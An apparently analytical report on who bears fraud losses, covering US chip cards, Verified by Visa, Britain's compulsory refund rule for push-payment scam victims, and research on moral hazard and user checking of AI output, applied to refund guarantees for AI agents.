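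One likely reason is that American terminals would still read the stripe. A criminal can hide a device in a fuel pump or cash machine to copy customers' cards, then make a counterfeit with a deliberately damaged chip. When the terminal can't read the chip, it may fall back to the stripe, and the copied data work as they did before 2015. Banks are generally liable for fraud on these fallback transactions, so a shop with a chip reader has little financial reason to refuse the card, even though the cashier is the one who can see that the chip doesn't work.

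Another reason is the missing PIN, because a chip shows that the card is genuine but not that the person holding it is the owner. On dual-message networks, fraud with lost or stolen cards rose from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.5 in 2021 and 4.8 in 2023. On single-message networks, it rose from 1.1 to 2.2 over the same period. Some of those networks had begun to allow small purchases without a PIN. Many other countries introduced chips and PINs together, and in Australia and France such fraud was below 1 basis point in 2021.

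The liability rules help to explain why Americans got the chip without the PIN. All the networks made merchants without chip terminals bear the losses from counterfeit cards, so a shop needed only a chip terminal, not PINs, to avoid that liability. Mastercard, American Express and Discover also put losses from lost and stolen cards on whichever side had the weaker security, but Hayashi and colleagues note that Visa did not.

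These figures cover only banks with more than $10 billion in assets, whose cards account for over two-thirds of debit spending. Hayashi had to estimate how much of that spending took place in shops, and assumed that all fraud with lost and stolen cards took place there. The figures also don't show what would have happened without chips. If criminals were copying many more cards by 2021, chips could have been preventing a great deal of counterfeit fraud even though its rate stayed flat. Comparisons between networks and countries make it hard to believe that the American arrangement worked well, but they don't isolate the effect of the liability rule.

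### Who bore the losses

The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* report, published in December 2025, covers all debit card fraud at the larger banks, including online purchases and prepaid cards. The losses below are its total fraud rate multiplied by each party's share.

| Losses per $10,000 of debit card spending | 2011 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks that issued the cards | $4.70 | $5.00 |
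| Merchants | $3.00 | $8.80 |
| Cardholders | $0.10 | $3.80 |
| Total | $7.80 | $17.60 |

Fraud more than doubled while the banks' own losses per dollar of spending hardly changed. The chip rule explains only part of this, because online purchases grew to almost half of debit spending by 2023, and merchants usually pay for online fraud. Still, the banks and networks that decide how customers prove their identity now bear a much smaller share of the losses when the method fails.

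The increase for cardholders is harder to explain, since no regulation or network rule changed their protection between 2011 and 2021. Part of it comes from prepaid cards, which have very high fraud rates and whose users bore 56% of the losses in 2023. It also appears on ordinary debit cards. On dual-message networks, cardholders' losses from in-person fraud reached 2.5 basis points in 2021 and rose by another 0.8 by 2023. Hayashi suggests that more customers may be reporting fraud late, or that banks may have become stricter about refunds, but has no data to test either explanation. If banks have become stricter, the legal limits on what customers owe protect them less in practice than on paper.

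### Fraud moves online

Britain introduced chips and PINs together between 2003 and about 2006. Fraud with lost and stolen cards fell, and counterfeiting became harder until criminals learned to use copied British cards abroad. Meanwhile, Steven Murdoch and Anderson report in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* (2010) that fraud by internet, phone and post rose by 118% between 2003 and 2008, to £328.4 million. Total payment fraud fell from £563.1 million in 2004 to £491.2 million in 2006, then rose to £704.3 million in 2008. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so chips did not cause all of that increase. Anderson argued in *Failures on fraud* (2008) that the new cards had diverted fraud without stopping it.

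In the United States, online, phone and postal fraud on ordinary debit cards rose gradually over the decade rather than surging straight after the switch, according to the Kansas City Fed (2025).

Anderson also found that British banks had economised on PIN terminals. In 2007 he and two colleagues examined the most popular models and found them trivially easy to tamper with. A bank that gave its merchants cheap terminals saved millions immediately, while the cards that criminals later copied came from many banks. Making banks liable for fraud may therefore do little to improve terminals if the bank that chooses a terminal bears only a small part of the resulting losses.

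### Verified by Visa

The industry responded to online fraud with 3-D Secure, the password check that American banks had been slow to promote. Visa's version, Verified by Visa, had 250 million users worldwide by 2010. Murdoch and Anderson thought it was probably the largest system of its kind, but they also considered it badly designed.

Customers who paid on a participating website saw a box asking for a bank password. The box had no address bar, so they couldn't easily tell whether the bank or a criminal had put it there. When one of the two researchers first encountered the system, he phoned his bank to check the web address behind the box, and the bank wrongly told him the site was fraudulent.

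Many customers chose their password in the middle of a purchase, after proving their identity with something as weak as a date of birth. Criminals were already copying the sign-up page to collect bank details. One bank asked customers to type in their cash machine PIN. Another invited anyone who entered two wrong passwords to choose a new one.

Visa's and Mastercard's authentication system spread because of its liability terms. Merchants who adopted it bore less of the loss from disputed payments. Banks could pass that loss to customers through their own terms, and the Royal Bank of Scotland's terms made customers financially responsible for every use of its version. Under Regulation E, American banks cannot do this with debit cards, which may be part of the reason they were less keen. Better-designed login systems such as OpenID came with no agreement about who would pay when something went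 wrong, and few organisations were willing to rely on them. Anderson (2012) called the Visa and Mastercard system perhaps the most successful authentication protocol ever, despite its poor design.

Murdoch and Anderson did not measure how much fraud the system stopped, and even a weak password check may block some thieves. Murdoch also worked part-time for Cronto, whose product the paper recommends as a stopgap. But the security flaws they describe are specific, and anyone shopping online could have checked many of them.

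They proposed keeping the liability shift, but regulators would allow banks to move losses to customers only once the technology let customers control which payments they approved. The bank would show the customer the amount and the merchant's name and ask for a code to approve that payment.

### Rules that name a precaution

Liability speeds up the adoption of whatever precaution the rule requires, which may not be the one that works. The chip rule spared merchants from losses if they had chip terminals, so they installed them. Verified by Visa did so if they added a password box. In both cases a merchant could avoid the loss without preventing the fraud, and had little to gain from doing more than the rule required.

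Regulation E has no such exemption, so a bank must refund an unauthorised withdrawal even if it has bought good equipment. The case for loss guarantees relies on this kind of rule, but the evidence for its effect on fraud is the cash machine comparison, which has no reliable totals. The data on chip cards are much better, but they come from a rule with an exemption.

An AI deployer could write the same kind of exemption into a guarantee. Suppose the maker of a shopping agent promised to refund unwanted purchases unless the user had clicked "approve". The maker would have a strong reason to add an approval box to each purchase, and users who saw thirty boxes a week would soon click without reading. Unwanted purchases might continue at nearly the same rate, with the users paying for them. If the maker had to refund even the unwanted purchases that users had approved, it would save money by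 finding out which boxes people read.

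## What happened when British banks had to refund scam victims

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers whom a scammer tricks into sending money. A firm must pay even if it did nothing wrong, and it can't avoid liability by installing a particular device, as American shops could with chip terminals. That makes the British rule the best recent test of a compulsory loss guarantee. Scam losses fell by about a fifth in the rule's first year. The rule probably caused some of the fall, but scams it doesn't cover grew at the same time.

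### The voluntary code and the rule that replaced it

British consumers lost £485 million to authorised push payment scams in 2022 and £460 million in 2023. Many large banks already refunded part of these losses under a voluntary code that began in May 2019. Signatories agreed to refund their customers unless an exception applied, such as the customer paying too little attention to warnings. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, and firms outside the code refunded 17%. The 17% excludes TSB, which never signed the code but had its own refund guarantee and refunded about 80%.

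Average losses on payments outside the code were almost four times those on payments it covered. This doesn't show that the code prevented scams, because banks chose whether to sign, and a bank with good fraud controls risked less by signing.

The code gave the bank that received the money much less financial reason to act. Scammers usually collect payments through "mule" accounts, which they or their helpers hold at ordinary banks. The receiving bank can check who opens an account and watch for suspicious deposits. Under the code, signatories were supposed to take steps to keep scammers from using their accounts, but a receiving bank generally paid no part of the refund.

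Under the compulsory rule, the sending firm refunds the customer up to £85,000 per claim and recovers half of the refund from the receiving firm. It may deduct an excess of up to £100. If a customer sends £2,000 to a fake landlord and the sending firm deducts the full excess, the customer loses £100 and each firm pays £950. The rule covers Faster Payments, the system that carries most transfers between British accounts. The Bank of England introduced a similar rule for CHAPS, which people use for large payments such as house purchases.

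| Terms | Customer bears | Sending firm bears | Receiving firm bears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary code: the bank had signed and accepts the claim | £0 | £2,000 | £0 |
| Voluntary code: the bank had not signed and refuses | £2,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Compulsory rule, with the full excess | £100 | £950 | £950 |

A bank that signed the code and used to refund the whole £2,000 now pays less than half of it. The rule gives such a bank less reason than the code did to prevent scams on payments its own customers send. The new pressure on signatories came from scam payments into accounts they held.

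Splitting the loss addresses Shavell's point that a party who pays nothing has no reason to help, but each firm still gets only half the benefit of its own precautions. Suppose a receiving firm could prevent £50,000 of scams by spending £30,000 on checks. The checks would save it only £25,000 in refunds, so it wouldn't buy them without some other reason.

The sending firm can refuse a refund if the customer fell short of a "standard of caution" through gross negligence. To meet the standard, customers must consider clear warnings, report the scam promptly and within 13 months of the last payment, answer reasonable questions, and either report the scam to the police or let the bank do so. Firms can't apply this standard or the excess to customers whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

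The Payment Systems Regulator's refund rule for Faster Payments protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, or disputes with genuine sellers over faulty goods. The regulator first proposed a limit of £415,000 per claim, then lowered it to £85,000. The change made little difference in the first year, when firms in the evaluation received only 108 otherwise valid claims above the lower limit.

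### How far losses fell

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics, a consultancy, to evaluate its policy. The consultants used data from 19 firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments transactions, along with 15 survey responses and 25 interviews.

They dated each scam by when the customer paid, because some victims don't realise for months that anything is wrong. They also counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so that the latest months were comparable with earlier ones. In 2023 this captured 80% of the losses that victims eventually reported. Frontier Economics then fitted a simple model to the monthly totals:

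monthly losses = *a* + *b*₁ × (January to September 2024) + *b*₂ × (October 2024 onwards) + summer effects

Each bracket equals 1 in the months named inside it and 0 in all others. The term *a* is the average for April to December 2023, before the regulator published the final rule. The first bracket separates out the nine months when firms were preparing for the rule, and the summer effects allow for a peak that recurs every year. The estimate of *b*₂ was −£6.1 million a month, a fall of 21%, or £73 million a year. Moving the start of the preparation period three months earlier or later gave estimated falls of between £5.5 million and £7.0 million a month.

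The number of scam payments fell less steadily, from an average of 39,600 a month in 2023 to 34,700 after the rule began. In June 2025 it reached 44,600, above the 2023 peak. Small purchase scams, in which the buyer pays for goods that never arrive, caused much of this rise. Some firms also said scammers were telling victims to make several small payments to avoid triggering fraud alerts.

Claims for the most comparable group of scams rose by 20%, from £384 million in 2024 to £461 million in 2025, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. This rise may not contradict the fall, because many of the 2025 claims concern payments that customers made before the rule existed. UK Finance counts a claim when the firm closes it, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them.

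That delay explains only part of the difference. Without investment scams, UK Finance's total was still 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. The consultants' own data show a similar rise when scams are dated by claim instead of by payment. A rise of a fifth in claims is hard to reconcile with a lasting fall of a fifth in scams, though the consultants treat the two sources as consistent.

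The 21% is a reasonable estimate of the fall in the first year, but the fall may not have lasted. Scams may have increased again late in 2025, after the evaluation's data end in September. Victims may also have become slower to report, and the six-month limit would then make recent losses look too small. Firms refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than in any earlier quarter under the rule (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

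### How much credit the rule deserves

The rule applied to the whole market at once, so there was no control group. The model can show that losses were lower after October 2024, but not whether the rule was the reason. The consultants therefore checked whether the firms that stood to lose the most under the rule had improved the most.

| Change in scam losses relative to payments | Five firms with the highest rates in 2023 | Five firms with the lowest rates in 2023 |
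| --- | --- | --- |
| Money their accounts received | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by up to 23%, or did not fall |
| Money their customers sent | Fell by 43% to 88% | From a 36% fall to a 64% rise |

The interviews fit this pattern. One firm outside the code expected the rule to raise its losses to £15–20 million a year. After a review led by its chief executive, the firm began holding suspicious payments for investigation and built new models to detect scams. It called its financial exposure "the main driver behind the investment", and its losses were about half the forecast.

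Signatories more often said the rule had sped up work they were already planning. The exception was mule accounts, for which they now had to pay. One large bank said that without the rule it would not have been overhauling its mule controls during another big project.

This is good evidence that the prospect of paying changed what firms did, but weaker evidence of how many scams those changes prevented. A firm that had an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved without any rule, and the evaluation ranks firms by the same nine months it uses as the baseline for measuring their improvement.

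Other policies changed at about the same time. Confirmation of Payee, which warns customers when the name they enter doesn't match the account, spread to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024. Frontier Economics thinks most of its effect came earlier, because the largest banking groups, which handled about 90% of transactions, began introducing it in 2020. But the firms that adopted it later may include some of those with the worst scam rates. If so, name checks could account for part of the pattern in the table.

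Three weeks after the refund rule began, a new law gave firms more time to hold suspicious payments. Six of the 12 firms outside the code reported introducing or changing payment delays, compared with two of the 11 firms in the code. These figures can't separate the effect of the refund rule, which gave firms outside the code a new reason to delay payments, from the effect of the law, which allowed longer delays.

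The regulator had also begun publishing firms' scam and refund rates in October 2023. Most firms said they used the figures mainly to compare themselves with competitors, and customers showed no clear sign of leaving the worst performers. Publicity is therefore a less likely explanation for the fall.

The rule may also have prevented more than £73 million of losses. Online payments were growing and scammers had better AI tools, so losses might otherwise have risen, though nobody can observe by how much.

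The consultants conclude that the rule caused the fall "at least partially". But when the Payment Systems Regulator announced the results, it attributed the whole £73 million to its policy. The evidence supports the consultants' more cautious wording.

### Scams outside the rule

Scammers who find British accounts harder to use can ask victims to send money abroad, where the refund rule doesn't apply. Consumers' losses on international payments were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023. Between 2023 and 2025, they rose from £21 million to £60 million, and the number of claims rose from 3,200 to 11,900. These figures are estimates because UK Finance doesn't publish a separate consumer figure for international scams. Each year's figures cover the claims that firms closed that year.

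The timing suggests that the rule pushed some scams abroad, and most people the consultants interviewed thought that scammers had moved at least some of their activity elsewhere. But international scams might have grown even without the rule, and better monitoring of outgoing payments may have stopped some of them.

Losses on payments to crypto exchanges also rose, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. They were already rising before the regulator settled the rule, and fell slightly after it took effect. Many firms include these scams in their ordinary figures, so adding the whole increase to the international losses would count some losses twice.

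Scams between two accounts at the same firm grew from under 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000, but losses rose much less. The rule also excludes these scams, even though the firm can see both ends of the payment.

Total unauthorised fraud hardly changed, from £709 million in 2023 to £703 million in 2025. Within that total, card fraud rose by £44 million while online and telephone banking fraud fell by £48 million. Some firms said their new monitoring helped against every kind of fraud. Others, especially smaller ones, said they had taken staff and money away from other fraud work because refunds to scam victims showed up immediately in their accounts.

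### Costs and benefits

Firms spent an estimated £31 million to £42 million more a year on preventing scams because of the rule and the published scam data. Handling claims, reporting and other administration brought the total to between £44 million and £56 million a year. These figures rely on estimates from 17 firms, many of which had trouble separating the cost of the policies from what they would have spent anyway.

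Whether the policies were worth it depends on which scams the calculation includes.

| What the calculation includes | Reduction in losses per year | Net gain after firms' costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scams that victims reported within six months | £73 million | £17 million to £29 million |
| The same, plus an assumed fall in scams reported later | £91 million | £35 million to £47 million |
| The same, minus the whole rise in international scams | £52 million | −£4 million to £8 million |

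Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is probably positive, mainly because scams would otherwise have grown. That is plausible, but the result depends heavily on how many scams moved abroad. If firms' costs were at the top of the range, the policies would at least break even if they caused no more than £35 million of the £39 million rise in international losses. Without the assumed fall in scams that victims report later, that limit drops to £17 million.

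The calculation leaves out the distress scams cause. In a survey for the regulator, only 15% of victims said a scam had no long-term effect on them, and a refund doesn't remove the shame or loss of trust. The calculation also leaves out the harm from delaying honest payments. Firms said they delayed these payments more often, but they didn't measure the delays consistently. One firm worried that a delay could stop a business from paying its staff on time.

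The calculation leaves out refunds because they only move a loss from the customer to the firms. Firms' total spending on refunds stayed about the same, since they refunded a larger share of smaller losses. Individual firms' spending changed much more, with changes ranging from a fall of £14 million a year to a rise of £18 million. For one firm, the extra refunds equalled 2.6% of revenue.

Scam losses fell by about £73 million a year, and customers received the whole benefit because firms spent as much on refunds as before. About £39 million of the gain came from the higher refund rate. The other £34 million came from scams that no longer happened and that firms would not have refunded under the old arrangements.

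### How much of the money victims got back

Official sources put the share of losses refunded at 65%, 88% or 97%. The 65% figure is the most useful for a victim who wants to know the chance of getting money back. It is the amount refunded as a share of the value of all confirmed scams in the firms' data, including many that the rule doesn't cover, such as payments to crypto exchanges. Measured the same way, the share was 54% before the rule.

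The Payment Systems Regulator calculates the 88% by dividing refunds by the value of claims that firms accepted as at least partly valid. If victims lost £100 and firms accepted claims for £74 but refunded £65, refunds would be 65% of losses and 88% of accepted claims. The rate for accepted claims is below 100% because their value still includes the excess, amounts above £85,000, and individual payments that the firm rejected.

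When the Payment Systems Regulator announced the evaluation, it gave 97% as the refund rate for claims within the policy's scope but did not show the calculation. The evaluation also gives 97% as the share of claims that firms closed within 35 business days, which measures speed rather than refunds.

After the rule began, refund rates varied widely between firms, from 21% to 94%. Former signatories refunded 73% of losses overall, while the other firms refunded 35%, up from 16%. Some of this variation comes from how firms record claims and how many of their customers fall for scams the rule doesn't cover. But firms also decide similar cases differently. One consumer group described two matching cases in which one bank paid within five days and the other refused. The regulator has promised to consult before the end of 2026 on making firms apply the rule more consistently.

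### Customers' caution and false claims

Some firms feared that customers would take less care once they could expect a refund. Frontier Economics found no evidence that this had happened, though some of its measures could easily have missed it.

Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value, and 4% by number, because the customer had not met the standard of caution. They did not record such rejections before the rule, so nobody can tell whether the rate has risen. The rate also reflects how firms applied the exception more than how careful their customers were. Most larger firms rejected less than 1% of claims on this ground or none at all, and some complained that gross negligence was too hard to prove. One firm rejected 28% by value. The overall rate fell to 2% of claims in the first quarter of 2026, according to the regulator's later figures. This could mean that customers are being careful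 or that firms have stopped trying to use the exception.

A better reason to doubt that the rule changed behaviour is that few people knew about it. In January 2025, only 24% of the 1,509 people the regulator surveyed knew about the policy, and about half of recent victims had not tried to get their money back. But awareness may grow, and past refunds seem to raise expectations: 53% of people who had received one were confident of getting another, compared with 25% of those who had never been victims.

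Customers who had claimed before made up a growing share of claims, but that trend began before the rule and did not speed up afterwards. Some firms thought carelessness would show up first in small purchases. One argued that people buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace no longer had a reason to check the seller, but admitted it couldn't prove this. The number of purchase scam payments rose by more than 10%, but scammers moving to smaller payments to avoid the new controls could also have caused this.

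False claims are harder to count. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value because they thought the customer was lying. But among 18 firms that answered a separate survey, suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 a quarter before the rule to 2,600 after it. All of the increase came from medium-sized and large firms outside the old code. These firms had refunded little before the rule, so customers had less to gain from making a false claim.

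Some firms said they paid claims they doubted because they had too little time to gather proof. Consumer groups replied that a firm can pause the five-day deadline to investigate, and that if it doesn't, its suspicions may be weak. The claims that firms suspected were worth only £2.8 million a quarter, so false claims would have to be many times more common than firms think to outweigh the fall in scams.

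### Telecoms firms and online platforms

Banks see a scam only when the customer is about to pay. Online platforms are where 69% of these scams begin by number and 30% by value, while calls and texts account for another 31% by value. Under the British rule, a social network that runs an advertisement for a fake shop pays nothing towards the refund. Several people told the consultants that this puts the incentive to prevent scams in the wrong place, and the regulator has called for technology and telecoms firms to do much more.

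Singapore has extended liability to mobile operators. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, gives banks and operators specific duties, such as sending customers instant payment alerts and filtering texts for malicious links. A bank that fails in its duties bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the operator did not, the operator pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss, so the framework has the same weakness as the chip card rule. It also covers only certain phishing scams, in which a thief uses login details that the victim typed into a fake website, so the tenant who paid a fake landlord would get nothing.

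Australia's parliament passed a broader law, the Scams Prevention Framework, in February 2025. It allows the government to impose duties on banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms such as social networks, and firms that breach them can be fined more than A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from a firm that broke its duties, but they have no automatic right to a refund.

The Singaporean and Australian designs give more of the firms involved a reason to act against scams, but they pay fewer victims than the British rule. National scam totals are a poor guide to whether these designs prevent more scams, because Singapore's framework covers too few kinds of scam to have much effect on the country's total, and reported losses in Australia had begun to fall before its law passed.

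## Whether guarantees make users careless

A user who knows that a shopping agent's maker will refund every bad purchase has less reason to check the order before it goes through. Economists call this *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Britain's scam refunds led to no clear sign of moral hazard, but most people there didn't know they could get a refund.

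Carelessness, false claims and adverse selection are separate problems that need different remedies. Making users pay part of each loss encourages them to take care. A vendor also needs good records to catch false claims, such as one from a user who wanted a pair of shoes, regretted buying them and blames the AI agent. Adverse selection is the economists' term for a guarantee attracting the customers most likely to claim, and to deal with it the vendor has to charge riskier users more.

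### When both sides can prevent the loss

A car breaks down less often if the maker builds it well and the owner changes the oil, but neither can see how careful the other has been. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) models warranties on products of this kind. A generous warranty gives the maker more reason to build well and the owner less reason to maintain the car, while having no warranty does the reverse.

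In the model described in Coricelli and Luini's *Double Moral Hazard*, the two sides first agree on a price and a warranty, and then each chooses how much care to take. Because the price is already settled, only the warranty affects how much care they take. If it covers part of the loss, both sides generally take too little care, because each bears only part of the cost of a failure. The result is ambiguous for products where one side's care can replace the other's.

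Creti and Verdier (2011), in *Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms*, note the same conflict in accident law. In their model, the customer, the merchant and the card platform share each fraud loss. When merchants bear more of it, fewer accept cards, but those who do spend more on detecting fraud. The model can't show whether customers grow careless, because customers in it have no precautions to take.

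Suppose an AI agent fills in a user's tax return, with a 2% chance of a mistake that costs $1,000. Reading the return through takes $5 worth of the user's time and cuts the chance to 1%. This saves $10 on average, so the check is worth doing. If the vendor guarantees the full loss, the vendor gets that $10 saving and the user skips the check. If the guarantee has an excess, the part of each loss that the user pays, checking saves the user 1% of the excess. The check is then worth the user's time only if the excess is above $500, which means the vendor covers less than half of each loss.

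| Terms | User's expected saving from checking | Does the user check? | Vendor pays per $1,000 loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guarantee | $10 | Yes | $0 |
| Refund capped at $200 | $8 | Yes | $200 |
| $600 excess | $6 | Yes | $400 |
| $500 excess | $5 | No reason either way | $500 |
| $50 excess | $0.50 | No | $950 |
| Full refund | $0 | No | $1,000 |
| Full refund, but only for users who checked | $20 | Yes | $1,000 |

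A $50 excess, like the one on American debit cards, gives the user next to no reason to check.

Whether a larger excess can motivate both sides depends on what their precautions cost. Suppose extra testing by the vendor would cut the chance of a mistake by another half a percentage point, saving $5 per user. If the testing costs $1.50 per user, the vendor will do it as long as it bears more than $300 of each loss, so any excess between $500 and $700 motivates both sides. If the testing costs $3, the vendor has to bear more than $600, and no excess works for both, even though both precautions are worth their cost.

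The conflict arises because the vendor bears whatever part of the loss the user doesn't. Coricelli and Luini describe a 1982 proposal by the economist Kambhu in which the buyer can pay a different amount from what the seller receives, with a third party taking the difference. The vendor in the example might pay $1,000 into a public fund for every mistake, while the user still bore the loss. Both would then have a full incentive to take care, but the user would get no compensation.

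### Caps, time limits and conditions

A flat excess leaves small losses entirely with users. If an agent makes thousands of $300 mistakes, a vendor with a $600 excess pays for none of them. With a cap, the vendor has no reason to stop a loss from growing once it has passed the cap. Refunding a fixed percentage of every loss avoids both problems, but a higher percentage gives the vendor more reason to prevent losses and the user less.

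Ordinary warranties often limit cover by time. Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, explain that full cover for a short period can reward good quality without making the buyer careless for the rest of the product's life, because the maker chooses the quality before selling the product, while the buyer looks after it for years. This works less well for AI products, because vendors keep updating them. If cover ended after three months, the vendor would have less reason to test an update released in the fourth month.

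A vendor can also refuse to pay careless users. British banks can rarely refuse to reimburse scam victims on this ground, because gross negligence is hard to prove. A more precise condition, such as requiring users to read a tax return before filing it, is easier to apply. Microsoft attaches conditions to its promise to cover copyright claims.

In the table, the condition looks like the best term, because the user checks and the vendor still bears any remaining loss in full. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find two drawbacks. They model an expert, such as a doctor, who uses an AI system and can pay to check its advice. If the expert is liable for harm to patients, the expert checks whenever it is worthwhile, but the developer spends nothing on extra accuracy, because buyers can't see it and so won't pay for it. Making the developer liable gives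 it a reason to invest, but the expert may then check too little.

Making the developer liable only if the expert user has checked the output leads users to check more, sometimes too much. If reading the tax return took $15 worth of time and saved only $10, the user would still read it to avoid bearing an expected loss of $20. The rule also requires proof that the user checked, and sometimes proof of what the check found. De Chiara and colleagues warn that litigation could be unreasonably expensive.

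They find that if buyers could see how accurate a system was, making the user liable would be enough, because developers could charge more for accuracy. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, reach a similar result for users who judge the AI correctly, but not for those who overrate it, who check too little even when they pay for every mistake. Moving some of the liability to the manufacturer can then improve the AI's accuracy and, under certain conditions, make users check more. This could happen when checking is worth more if the AI is accurate. For example, a doctor's judgement about whether a patient would benefit from treatment is worth more if the diagnosis is right.

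### Customers who dispute their own purchases

Visa uses the term *friendly fraud* for disputes over legitimate purchases that the cardholder or someone in the household made. Some are accidental, as when a parent doesn't recognise something a child bought. But Visa reports that between 10% and 16% of consumers admit to disputing purchases they made. Their motives split evenly between economic hardship and wanting to avoid payment.

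Estimates of the total vary widely. Cardholders disputed $34 billion of transactions that went back to merchants in 2025, according to *Chargebacks* (Apgar, 2026), a report sponsored by Mastercard. Visa's report puts this kind of fraud at 14% of the chargebacks that financial institutions initiate. In Chargebacks911's *2026 Chargeback Field Report* (2026), merchants estimate it at 43.8% of their chargeback losses, and the company, using its own data, puts it at 86% of chargebacks. Applying these shares to the $34 billion gives totals from about $5 billion to $29 billion, but the shares don't all measure the same thing, and Chargebacks911 has a commercial interest in making the problem look large.

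The trend is also in doubt. Mastercard reports that 83% of card issuers think customers' growing awareness of the dispute process is increasing chargebacks. But Witten, in *The evolution of first-party misuse*, cites a 2025 report that found significant declines in such disputes.

These figures are weak evidence about moral hazard, since a customer can guard a card carefully and still lie about a purchase. But they suggest that false claims could cost the provider of an AI guarantee far more than the $15,000 a year that Anderson reported for cash machine claims at the average American bank. A shopping agent might also increase honest disputes, because users may not remember what they asked it to buy.

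### How carefully people check AI output

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formula for when a rational person accepts an AI's answer instead of working out their own:

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ / (γ + β)

P(AI) and P(human) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of the person's effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. The last term is how much less accurate than the person the AI can be before the effort is worthwhile. In the tax example, the effort costs $5 and $1,000 is at stake, so the AI can be half a percentage point less accurate. With a $50 excess, only $50 is at stake, so the AI can be ten percentage points less accurate.

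Experiments broadly support the view that people check more when mistakes cost them money. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of Wharton gave people logic puzzles and an AI assistant secretly set to answer some of them wrongly. In one experiment with 450 people, half earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they had got it right. Those who consulted the assistant rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without the payments or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

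In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that money alone had a smaller effect. They asked people about obscure visual details in films, offered them AI advice that was usually wrong, and always let them decline to answer. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question.

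| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

When money was at stake, people asked for the AI's advice an average of 4.5 times in six questions, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't. They still did worse than people who had neither AI nor money at stake. Much of the carelessness therefore came from having an answer in front of them, and would exist even without a guarantee.

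Higher stakes don't always improve decisions. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose an invented disease in computer-generated creatures. One group stood to lose a larger bonus and was told that the disease was life-threatening. They took longer over each case but followed the AI's wrong advice more often. Johnson suggests that they were unsure of their own judgement and deferred to the AI under pressure. The study is small, but it gives reason to doubt that a large excess would improve decisions in tasks that users don't understand.

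In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy didn't improve raters' overall accuracy, though it appeared to help on cases the AI had got wrong. How a product presents its answers also matters. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that fact-checkers made less effort when the AI's predictions were confident, even though they generally gave its predictions too little weight.

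Holstein and colleagues also tested the effect of paying people to do the work themselves. Their 180 participants identified distorted pictures with help from an AI. One group got a bonus for every picture they classified correctly without accepting the AI's suggestion. They accepted it for 13% of pictures, compared with 51% in a group without the bonus, but their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. In 45% of cases they chose to solve the picture themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway. Some had probably reached it on their own, but others admitted copying it to collect the bonus. A guarantee that requires users to "review" the output or approve each action could encourage the same behaviour.

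A better-designed bonus applied only to pictures the AI was unsure about. On pictures where people usually outperformed the AI, accuracy rose from 50% to 57%. Similarly, a vendor could ask for approval only when its agent is uncertain or about to do something irreversible, so users have fewer requests to read.

None of these experiments tests a guarantee, since participants face small rewards and penalties with no promise of compensation. The closest is a trial that Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered in August as *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*. They planned to give 400 people AI advice that is right two-thirds of the time and vary the penalty for a wrong answer from 12.5 to 37.5 cents, while keeping the reward at 25 cents. Lowering the penalty resembles lowering an insurance excess. But the trial has no group without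 a penalty, which would correspond to full cover, and its registration page shows no results.

Coricelli and Luini tested a warranty in a small laboratory market for an imaginary durable good. Students who bought a low-quality item paid for good maintenance 63% of the time with a warranty and 83% of the time without one. For high-quality items, the figures were 84% and 80%. The overall effect of the warranty was not statistically significant, so this is only a hint that cover makes people careless.

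### When the vendor decides the claim

Vendors also have a moral hazard. After an agent makes a bad purchase, the vendor usually holds the record of what the user asked for, what the agent did and which warnings appeared on screen. It may also decide how long to keep that record and whether to show it to the user. Conditions of cover give the vendor more power, because the same record is needed to show whether the user met them.

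Suppose the tax agent's vendor promises full refunds but rejects 60% of valid claims. On a $1,000 loss, it pays an average of $400, the same as with a $600 excess. Users who expect rejections will check their returns, but those who believe the promise won't. The vendor also has less than half the incentive to prevent errors that full refunds would give it. Hidden refusals can therefore leave both sides careless, whereas an openly stated $600 excess would give users a reason to check.

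Users can leave a vendor that treats claims unfairly, but most claims are private, so they may not hear about it. Regulation E requires the bank to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A voluntary guarantee could similarly require the vendor to pay unless its records show that an exclusion applies, give the user a copy of those records, and let an outside arbitrator settle disputes. The vendor could still reject false claims, but it would have to pay if it lost the records.

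### What users can still do

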